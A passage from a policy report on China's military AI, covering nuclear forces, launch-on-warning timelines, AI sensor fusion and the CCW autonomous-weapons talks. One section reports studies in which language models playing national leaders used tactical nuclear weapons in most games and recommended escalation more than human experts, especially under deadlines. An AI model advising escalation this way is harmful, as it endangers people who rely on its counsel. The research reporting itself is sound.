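| Different services adopt common data formats | Sensors and weapons from different makers can work together | Units may ignore the standard |

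Repeat purchases and routine use in ordinary units would support the view that China is closing the gap. The sceptics' case would be stronger after years of small one-off contracts, scripted drills and further cases of false training records. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA temporarily assigns personnel to large civilian AI projects, which some Chinese authors recommend as a way to gain experience.

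Small exercises can be more informative than large ones. In 2024 the PLA took a battalion-sized force to Tanzania without the civilian transport it would rely on near home, and its new network troops had to connect the force to a headquarters in China. This tested something the PLA finds difficult. Repeating the exercise while another unit jammed the connection would be a stronger sign of capability.

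Outsiders may see these signs late because the Pentagon's annual reports lag behind events, a delay War on the Rocks calls unavoidable. The absence of a sign has also become weaker evidence that nothing is happening since China's new rules on military information took effect.

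## Nuclear forces, early warning and the risk of escalation

The PLA also controls China's nuclear weapons, and some of the AI it wants for finding targets and advising commanders could help it detect a nuclear attack. The danger of a software error in that role depends largely on how quickly China plans to launch its missiles, and those plans are changing.

### China's arsenal in 2026

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the July edition of the annual Nuclear Notebook estimate. The detailed table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which publishes the Notebook, adds up to 620.

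| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, in silos and on trucks | 475 | 409 |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles | 300 | 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for systems entering service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

China keeps most of these warheads in storage. The Notebook estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. It also lists 320 launchers for the silo-based DF-31B but only about 150 warheads for them, so the number of silos is a poor guide to the number of usable weapons.

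The Department of War gave a similar total in its December 2025 report, putting the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. It said production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also judged that the PLA had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos at three new fields. To grow from 620 warheads in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 84 a year. That pace is possible, since the American estimate rose by about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024, but production would have to speed up again. Two reactors that could supply new plutonium are behind schedule.

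Some American officials expect China's arsenal to grow much more than the Pentagon forecasts. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) cites Christopher Yeaw's statement that China could reach nuclear "parity" with the United States in as little as four or five years. The Pentagon's forecast for 2030 falls well short of parity, whether compared with the total US stockpile of about 3,700 warheads or the roughly 1,700 that are deployed.

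### The no-first-use pledge

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper and said it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026). China did not acknowledge its nuclear build-up in the white paper.

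*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that China still follows its no-first-use policy in its doctrine and operations. Chinese missile crews rehearse launches on the assumption that an enemy has already struck, sometimes in simulated radioactive contamination. Critics inside China say the pledge would leave the country passive in a war over Taiwan, but they appear to be a minority.

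China's no-first-use pledge has limits. A 2004 PLA text on missile campaigns listed conventional attacks on nuclear plants, major cities or the regime as possible reasons to lower the threshold for nuclear threats. The text kept the no-first-use policy, so its purpose may have been to prepare officers to threaten first use without carrying it out. The US Department of War thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to deter conventional intervention as well. No outsider can verify what a Chinese leader would do if the regime were about to fall.

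### The move towards early warning counterstrike

For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later. It stored warheads apart from missiles, which would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days, according to a Program on Science and Global Security seminar notice. Under "early warning counterstrike", China would instead launch before the enemy's warheads land. The United States already has a similar option.

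Launch on warning appears in Chinese texts as well as American reports. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* said China could launch once it had confirmed that nuclear missiles were on their way. The 2020 edition dropped the passage but called for high alert and fast reactions.

China has built much of the equipment it would need to detect a missile attack and fire back quickly. The Department of War describes infrared satellites that detect a rocket's hot exhaust, large ground radars that can confirm the missile's path, and solid-fuel missiles in silos that crews can fire quickly. In December 2024 the PLA launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do in a real counterstrike.

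China appears to have the basic equipment to launch on warning, but it may not have adopted that posture. The Japan Times (2020) reported a former Chinese officer's claim that China could already detect incoming missiles and fire back within minutes. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) found the elements of a basic system in place but judged that the PLA did not appear to have changed its posture. Cheng thinks the change is under way. China may also be keeping launch on warning as an option for a crisis. *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Tong Zhao, 2015) had advised Beijing to avoid it at least in peacetime.

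Chinese writers disagree about whether launching on warning would break the no-first-use pledge. The 2013 textbook held that it would not, because the enemy would have fired first. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that it would and urged all nuclear states to give up launching on warning. Fu's objection is strongest when the warning is false, since China would then have started a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

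### How many minutes a leader would have

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect one within 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes.

China has published no figures for the later steps, so American ones have to stand in. Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, worked through a Russian attack minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. In his timeline, the president is briefed by minute 10 and gives an order at minute 17, and the last land-based missile leaves its silo about ten minutes later, at minute 27. Crews spend about five of those ten minutes sending, checking and entering the order, and about five firing the missiles. War on the Rocks also gives five minutes as the minimum launch sequence.

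Radar confirmation is harder for China than for the United States because China's known radars are on its own territory, while the United States has warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. If China's radars first detect a warhead 5,000 kilometres from its target, and it travels at about 400 kilometres a minute, it will land roughly 12 minutes later. Confirmation would then come about 18 minutes into a 30-minute flight.

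| Minutes after the enemy's launch | Satellites alone | Satellites and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches a command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Staff have assessed it and briefed the leader | 10 | 10 |
| Radar confirms the attack | – | 18 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 20 | 20 |
| **Time left to decide** | **10 minutes** | **2 minutes** |

In the second column's scenario, a leader could start considering a response at minute 10 but would have only two minutes after the confirmation. If the radars detected the warhead at 4,000 kilometres, no time would remain. Published estimates vary just as widely. Tong Zhao estimated that Chinese leaders would have about 15 minutes at most, while Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates that an American president would have two or three.

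AI could shorten only some of these steps. It cannot make a rocket rise into a satellite's view or a warhead cross a radar's horizon any sooner. It could help staff assess the alert, and cutting that step from six minutes to two would give a leader who relied on satellites 14 minutes instead of 10, though a leader who insisted on radar would still have two minutes. Software might also save a minute or two in preparing and checking the order.

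A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15 minutes. Leaders would then have to give any order by minute 5, one minute after the alert, so even instant assessment would leave them only that minute to decide.

The largest time saving in the table, eight minutes, comes from not waiting for radar. A leader might be tempted to skip that wait if software seemed to make the satellite's warning trustworthy by itself.

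### When software merges the evidence

The United States requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a safeguard called dual phenomenology. A false alarm in September 1983 shows why. A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because ground radars had detected nothing and a real attack would probably involve far more missiles.

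China has both satellites and radars, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably lacks a firm rule that both must confirm an attack. They found PLA-linked researchers using machine learning to combine readings from several sensors into one assessment. This can reduce noise and keep the system working when a sensor fails. But an officer who sees "attack, 98 per cent" may not know whether two sensors agreed or a high-confidence reading from one outweighed another that detected nothing.

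As with submarine alarms, such a figure means little without an estimate of how common real attacks are. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once in 20 years, and the risk of a real attack in a calm year is one in 10,000. False alarms then outnumber real ones by 500 to one. If a war over Taiwan raised the yearly risk of attack to one in ten, real alarms would outnumber false ones by two to one. Software trained only on infrared images and radar tracks would give the same confidence level in both cases. It would also have no recording of a real nuclear attack to train on.

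There is some evidence that the PLA puts speed first. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about missing an attack. Richter and Tom also report that a missile force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

But the evidence that a safeguard is missing comes largely from journal articles, most of them published between 2017 and 2022, which describe what researchers have tried, not how the deployed system works. Designers can also fuse the data and still show each sensor's result separately. In 2021 the *PLA Daily* cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom consider it unlikely that China has an automated retaliation system.

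*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) finds that US forces accept the risk of false alarms in missile warning for regional conflicts to gain time. That is reasonable when an alarm sends troops into shelters, but it would be reckless if an alarm could trigger a nuclear launch.

### Language models in simulated crises

After the alert, an AI adviser could also make a leader too certain of what the enemy intends. Several researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises.

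In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models could choose any step from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

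In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven language models on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen2, one of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference matters because PLA units have asked for later Qwen models, though a unit could change this tendency by retraining its copy or giving it different instructions.

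These tests lack a human baseline. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the human teams, and changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

Payne's 95 per cent figure is not a forecast. His models ruled imaginary countries alone, with no frightened public or dissenting ministers. The game also offered tactical nuclear weapons as a move, and having that option encourages players to try it. Newer models have since replaced all the ones used in these experiments, and China is far more likely to use a model as an adviser than to let it give orders. The effect of deadlines is more worrying, because a real nuclear alert would leave only a few minutes to decide. Anyone testing a model as an adviser should check whether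 its advice changes under a deadline.

### Hunting the weapons that would retaliate

AI could make a crisis dangerous long before any warning of an attack. A nuclear power is safest when it is sure that some of its weapons would survive an attack, because its leaders then do not have to rush to launch. If AI helped the United States find China's submarines and truck-mounted missiles, Chinese leaders might fear losing them and plan to launch earlier.

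The earlier evidence suggests that AI will not make submarines easy to find in the open ocean, but China's missile submarines are relatively noisy and may stay near China. China's missile trucks are also vulnerable, because satellites can photograph roads and bases repeatedly and software can search the images for launchers faster than people can. Chinese experts already worry that AI-enabled cyber and conventional weapons threaten the survival of their country's nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

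The Notebook's table lists 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, not counting any whose number is unknown. If the United States had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, about 13 would survive. Even at 99 per cent, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that at least one survived (1 − 0.99^132 ≈ 0.73). Some of these launchers carry up to three warheads. An American president would have to be extremely confident in the software to risk losing a city. The calculation also leaves out China's silos and submarines.

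Missile defence makes the result look worse to Beijing. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11. If only 13 single-warhead missiles survived, two would get through even if the interceptors worked perfectly. China can respond by building more missiles, as it is doing, or by launching them sooner.

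More missiles and decoys would reduce the pressure to launch on warning. China can also hide mobile launchers in tunnels or jam satellites. The danger is that Chinese planners cannot measure how good American software is and may prepare for the worst case.

### Strikes on shared systems

China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and its crews can apparently swap one for the other in the field. In a war over Taiwan, US forces would want to destroy these missiles, which can hit ships and the American base on Guam. Foreign Policy (2025) warns that Beijing could read such strikes, or attacks on the missiles' command centres, as an attempt to remove its nuclear deterrent.

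AI makes the problem worse by speeding up targeting without resolving the ambiguity. Image software may recognize a DF-26 launcher from above, but it cannot detect whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. If a third of the launchers have a nuclear role and they are mixed at random with the others, an attack on only five launchers has an 87 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. China could lower that chance by keeping nuclear brigades apart from conventional ones, provided American planners knew where the nuclear brigades were.

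Cyberattacks on shared networks pose a similar problem. Jiang (2026) writes that Chinese strategists expect uncertain attribution to cause miscalculation, and that satellite internet such as Starlink has blurred the line between space and cyber security. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* adds that an attack on satellite ground stations could reach nuclear command systems. An American unit might break into a station only to disrupt reports on ship movements. Chinese officers who lost a missile warning link at the same time could mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

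Recent experience suggests that governments do not automatically respond to such strikes with nuclear weapons. Ukraine hit Russian early warning radars in 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in 2025 without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a disarming nuclear strike to follow. Chinese leaders under American attack could not rule one out. Shared systems may also discourage the United States from attacking, which would suit China.

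### Faster fighting and slower diplomacy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association expected AI to bring an era of "flash wars". It argued that people would have to rely on intelligent weapons in fights too fast for them to follow, such as those in cyberspace. APLN likewise warns in its report that AI could speed up a crisis and make a nuclear crisis extremely urgent.

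If Chinese and American drones met near Taiwan and each side's software treated the other's evasive turn as an attack, the drones could destroy each other within a minute and alert nearby missile batteries. Diplomats might need hours to establish what happened. High-level contact can fail even in peacetime. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

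The evidence for this danger is mostly reasoning by analogy, because no two nuclear powers have fought a war at machine speed. Fast weapons also do not necessarily force leaders to decide quickly. A president who has lost twenty drones can still wait until morning to respond. The risk is greater if each side has planned for its next attack to start automatically, or if leaders fear they will lose their missiles by waiting.

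Xi has concentrated power in himself, and Cheng thinks he is unlikely to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons on their own authority. This protects against a rash officer, but it also means that staff have to reach Xi within minutes. The time budget allows ten minutes to brief him, which may be too short because subordinates fear bringing bad news.

### The case that AI could calm a crisis

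Better warning can also help prevent a war. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who fear AI in nuclear command also see stabilizing effects, including earlier warning and more consistent tracking of an opponent's forces. Software that monitored hundreds of American bases might show that bombers remained on the ground and submarines kept to their usual patterns. A Chinese leader who had heard rumours of an attack would then have a reason to wait.

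Some Chinese analysts argue that AI could improve early warning data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. The first two claims are plausible, since researchers at China's air force early warning academy have studied what makes infrared satellites raise false alarms. The third depends on how the PLA uses any time saved. It could give leaders longer to decide, check the warning a second time, or require crews to launch sooner.

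China could also use early warning to protect its missiles on the ground. Tong Zhao suggested that, after detecting an attack, the PLA could order its mobile missiles to disperse or move into deep tunnels. Most would need more than 20 minutes to get far, but even a short move might save some of them. If the alarm proved false, China could recall the missiles, which it could not do after launching them.

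The case that AI can calm a crisis is therefore strongest for the days before a possible attack, when analysts can compare many kinds of evidence and correct a mistake, and weaker for the final minutes. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) similarly describes gains in efficiency but severe risks to nuclear decisions.

### How Chinese and American experts see the danger

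In its 2025 white paper, China accused the United States of deliberately "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense", and said it was improving its own early warning, rapid response and ability to penetrate defences. The *PLA Daily* called the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, a threat to strategic stability, according to IDSA's *Sylloge on China* (2025). The retired general Yao Yunzhu has explained that some Chinese opponents of no first use fear the United States could disarm China without using a nuclear weapon, by destroying most of its missiles with precise conventional strikes and stopping the rest with missile defences.

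American analysts usually pay more attention to China's growing arsenal, its secrecy and the chance of a false alarm than to the fact that the United States has accepted the risks of launching on warning since the Cold War. The Chinese nuclear scholar Li Bin describes this habit in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. He writes that experts in both countries are highly sensitive to changes on the other side and less sensitive to changes on their own.

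Chinese writers worry that American AI could find China's missiles, but many see promise in AI for China's own nuclear forces. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates one analysis that describes how AI could recognize an attack faster, improve command systems and make launchers more autonomous. The passage is a survey of possible uses, not a Chinese plan. Other Chinese experts are more cautious. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, argued in 2024 that higher readiness among the major nuclear powers would make false alarms more likely. His criticism applies to China's new posture as much as to America's.

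Foreign readers may overrate the influence of these scholars. Tong Zhao wrote in 2026 that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. He attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's perceived weakness had invited American assertiveness. If he is right, reassurance about missile defence might ease Beijing's fears without stopping the build-up.

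## China's position in the international talks on autonomous weapons

In April 2018 the Chinese delegation at UN talks in Geneva called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China still supports a treaty in principle, but it now wants to wait until conditions are right, and it would ban only weapons that few armed forces would want. In November 2026 most governments at the talks wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States and Russia led the opposition, while China avoided taking a side in public.

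The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members. It regulates particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### From a ban on use to "when the conditions are mature"

China's 2018 proposal covered only the use of autonomous weapons, so states could still have developed, tested and stockpiled them. The CCW has a precedent for this in its 1995 protocol, which bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development. Still, a state with a stockpile of autonomous weapons could start using them on the first day of a war.

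In December 2021 China published a position paper on military AI in general. According to the South China Morning Post, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said when presenting it that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". He also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". The paper consists of principles and does not name any weapon that China would give up.

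China became more specific in a 2022 working paper, which divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones that states should prohibit and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate. It has since become more cautious about timing. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, explains that Beijing first wants states to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what the rules should cover. Because the CCW works by consensus, China has a say in when states have reached that agreement.

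### What the five conditions would forbid

The 2022 paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. China had already used the same five in 2018 to describe lethal autonomous weapons. A hypothetical drone with an explosive warhead, sent by the PLA over Taiwan's coast, shows how they work. It searches 100 square kilometres for mobile air defence launchers and attacks the first vehicle that its software identifies as one. An officer chooses the area and the type of target, and can call off the attack by radio.

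| Condition | Meaning | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It can kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | No, an officer can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it after it starts | No, while the radio link works |
| Indiscriminate effects | It kills regardless of the target | No, it looks for one type of vehicle |
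| Uncontrolled evolution | It learns by itself and goes beyond what people expected | No, its software stays the same |

The Lieber Institute reads the conditions as cumulative, meaning China would ban only a weapon that meets all five. Treating any one condition as enough makes little sense, because lethality alone would then outlaw every rifle. The drone meets only one of the five. If jamming cut its radio link, it would arguably meet three, but China's ban would still not cover it.

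The drone could also be very inaccurate without falling under the ban. Suppose the area contains two launchers and 300 lorries, and the software recognizes both launchers but mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher. It would then identify five "launchers", three of them lorries. If it were equally likely to find any of the five first, it would have a 60 per cent chance of attacking a lorry. Using the drone might well violate the law of war, but it does not meet the fourth condition because it does distinguish between targets, however badly.

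A weapon would meet all five conditions only if it attacked indiscriminately, could not be stopped and changed its own behaviour in unexpected ways. Such a weapon would endanger the army that launched it, so a ban would require the PLA, or any other armed force, to give up almost nothing.

China would also regulate the weapons it does not ban. Its 2022 paper describes acceptable weapons as always under human control, lawful to use, and open to suspension by a person at any time. An autonomous drone fails this test if jamming prevents its operator from suspending it, but it does not meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon either. This gap is serious because such drones are likely to face jamming in a war.

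### UN votes and the military AI summits

China's votes at the United Nations have been more consistent than its statements. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. The table shows the votes on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and both countries' choices at three summits on responsible military AI.

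| Occasion | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| UN committee, 2023: 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | Abstained | For |
| UN committee, 2024: 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstentions | Abstained | For |
| UN committee, 2025: 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | Abstained | Against |
| UN committee, 2026: 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions | Abstained | Against |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed the text | Endorsed the text |
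| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed the text |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China's preference for the CCW might explain some of its abstentions, such as the one on the 2024 resolution, which set up additional consultations in New York. It does not explain the abstention in 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the resolution of 29 October called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. China still abstained, while the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against.

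The texts from all three summits were voluntary, so the two that China declined, in Seoul and A Coruña, would not have bound it legally. The Seoul text, which about 60 countries endorsed, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi accepted that principle two months later in a bilateral statement with the US president, so China's objection was probably to something else. China may prefer talks in which it can block wording to summits where the hosts prepare a text and other countries choose whether to sign. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

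### The text that experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what a set of rules might contain. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The final version, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and time.

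The drone over Taiwan's coast would fit this description, since its software chooses which vehicle to attack and when. By joining the consensus, China accepted a much wider description of these weapons than its own five conditions. The description only establishes which weapons the talks are about, so China has not agreed to ban them. But states have now agreed on a description, which Beijing had said they needed to do before they could negotiate.

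States still disagree about what the rules should forbid. The agreed text, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, includes these measures:

- Armed forces should use the weapons under a responsible human command and suitably limit the types of target, the area and the duration.
- People should be able to stop or disable a weapon where this is feasible.
- States should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.
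- Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways nobody can predict.

The text had been stronger until the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post account of a closed session in which American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions, removing requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Xinhua had an obvious interest in a story that embarrassed Washington, though this one also embarrassed Moscow.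 Austria also complained to the conference's preparatory committee that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol and argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument.

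Support for a treaty had grown over the previous year. In September 2025, 39 CCW members backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), including Pakistan, a close partner of China, but not China itself. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure from the middle of the conference, but according to Jurist this includes states that were merely open to negotiating. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's worldwide total as 130, against about a dozen opponents. These totals are hard to compare because they are based on different tests of support. A state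 like China, which favours a treaty later but abstains on resolutions now, could count as a supporter under some tests but not others.

The United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and it raised procedural objections during the conference. In September it had said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form that control took.

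| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | A document whose legal force remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

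The decision gives the experts two more years to write a full document and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Their previous task was only to agree on what the document might contain. The recommendation requires consensus, so the countries that opposed a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

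ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are partly right, because the members endorsed a common text after more than ten years of talks but did not commit to a treaty.

They also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference, and could not formally review how the convention was working. In a working paper, China (2025) had urged members to use the conference for a comprehensive review of that kind.

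At the preparatory committee in September, China said it expected the conference to reach "a mutually acceptable mandate for next step work" through consensus-based negotiations, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. It neither asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty nor argued against one. In November it joined the consensus on the extension. The final document does not name any objecting states, and press accounts attribute the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to the United States and Russia. It is not known whether China also resisted a treaty in private, but with those two countries objecting openly, it had no need to block negotiations itself.

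### Why China takes this position

Chinese officials say their policy balances humanitarian principles with legitimate security needs. They argue that states must know what they are regulating before they write binding rules, and that the CCW is the right forum because the major military powers belong to it. Both arguments have some force. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind the militaries that worry China most. Japan, which sees China as a military threat, also told the UN in 2024 that rules would be effective only if countries with advanced technology took part, and it preferred rules that were not legally binding. But negotiators often settle definitions while they write a treaty, and Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

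Concern about uncontrolled weapons is probably part of China's motive, since the party has its own reasons to keep people in charge. Some Chinese scholars are also wary of adopting AI too quickly. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". However, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, found few such warnings, and most of the articles urged China to move faster. The sample may overstate enthusiasm, since people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, but it shows little sign of pressure on the PLA to hold back.

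Critics suspect that China wants to restrain its rivals while keeping its own freedom to build autonomous weapons. The evidence supports the second claim much better than the first. The Lieber Institute calls the 2022 threshold "remarkably narrow" and says it leaves out many weapons that China is developing. Chinese writers have a reason to want American restraint. Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation wrote in 2017 that "being backward means being under the control of others", and Li Song's appeal to "great powers" in 2021 fits the same worry. But a rule that forbids almost nothing would not restrain the United States either. If Beijing mainly wanted to hold back a stronger rival, it would have more reason to back the seven-state proposal.

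China may also want to look better than the United States to developing countries, many of which want a treaty. By supporting one in principle and abstaining where the United States now votes no, it can agree with their aim without accepting limits. But this can't be its main goal. It could have joined 163 other states in voting for the October resolution, with few consequences for itself. It apparently abstained because it did not want to endorse immediate negotiations, even in a nonbinding resolution.

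The most likely explanation is that China wants to keep its options open without doing much damage to its diplomatic standing. It is willing to give up weapons that not even their owners could control, and it wants to keep the ones that might be useful in a war over Taiwan. This explanation can be tested over the next two years. If the experts agree on which weapons to prohibit and China still says that conditions are not mature, its support for a treaty will look much less sincere. Its case for waiting would look more convincing if it dropped the requirement that a weapon meet all five conditions.

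### The American record by the same standard

The United States has not proposed a legal ban even as narrow as China's. It has long preferred voluntary rules, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries joined, but China did not. American policy has since moved further from the majority. The United States voted for the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against those of 2025 and 2026, while China abstained each time.

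The United States has been more open than China about its rules for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon publishes its directive on them. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review many new systems. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but outsiders can read it and ask whether the Pentagon follows it. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and must therefore check whether new weapons are lawful, but it reveals very little about how it does so. The United States never ratified that protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

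The American advantage may not last. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but by late September it had not published a new version. The existing version contains provisions similar to those that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* found that the PLA closely follows and copies American policies and practices, and suggested that Washington could use this influence to encourage safer ones. If the Pentagon weakens its requirements for human review, it will have less chance of persuading the PLA to adopt similar ones.

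## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

While the Geneva talks moved slowly, Xi Jinping discussed AI directly with two American presidents. Four of his meetings with them since November 2024 led to statements about AI. Each government gave its own account, and only the 2024 accounts closely match.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same pledge |
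| Beijing, May 2026 | Spoken remarks about "guardrails" and a protocol | An agreement to "launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on risks and benefits; "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: no "major military operation" without a human involved | AI should always remain "under human control" |

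### The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese account of the talks, describes the Lima pledge in the same words as the White House. The two countries had never before agreed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the pledge followed months in which China reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks, according to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The pledge was China's first such public commitment, but President Biden gave up little by making it, because a month earlier he had barred his own government from using AI to bypass its launch procedures.

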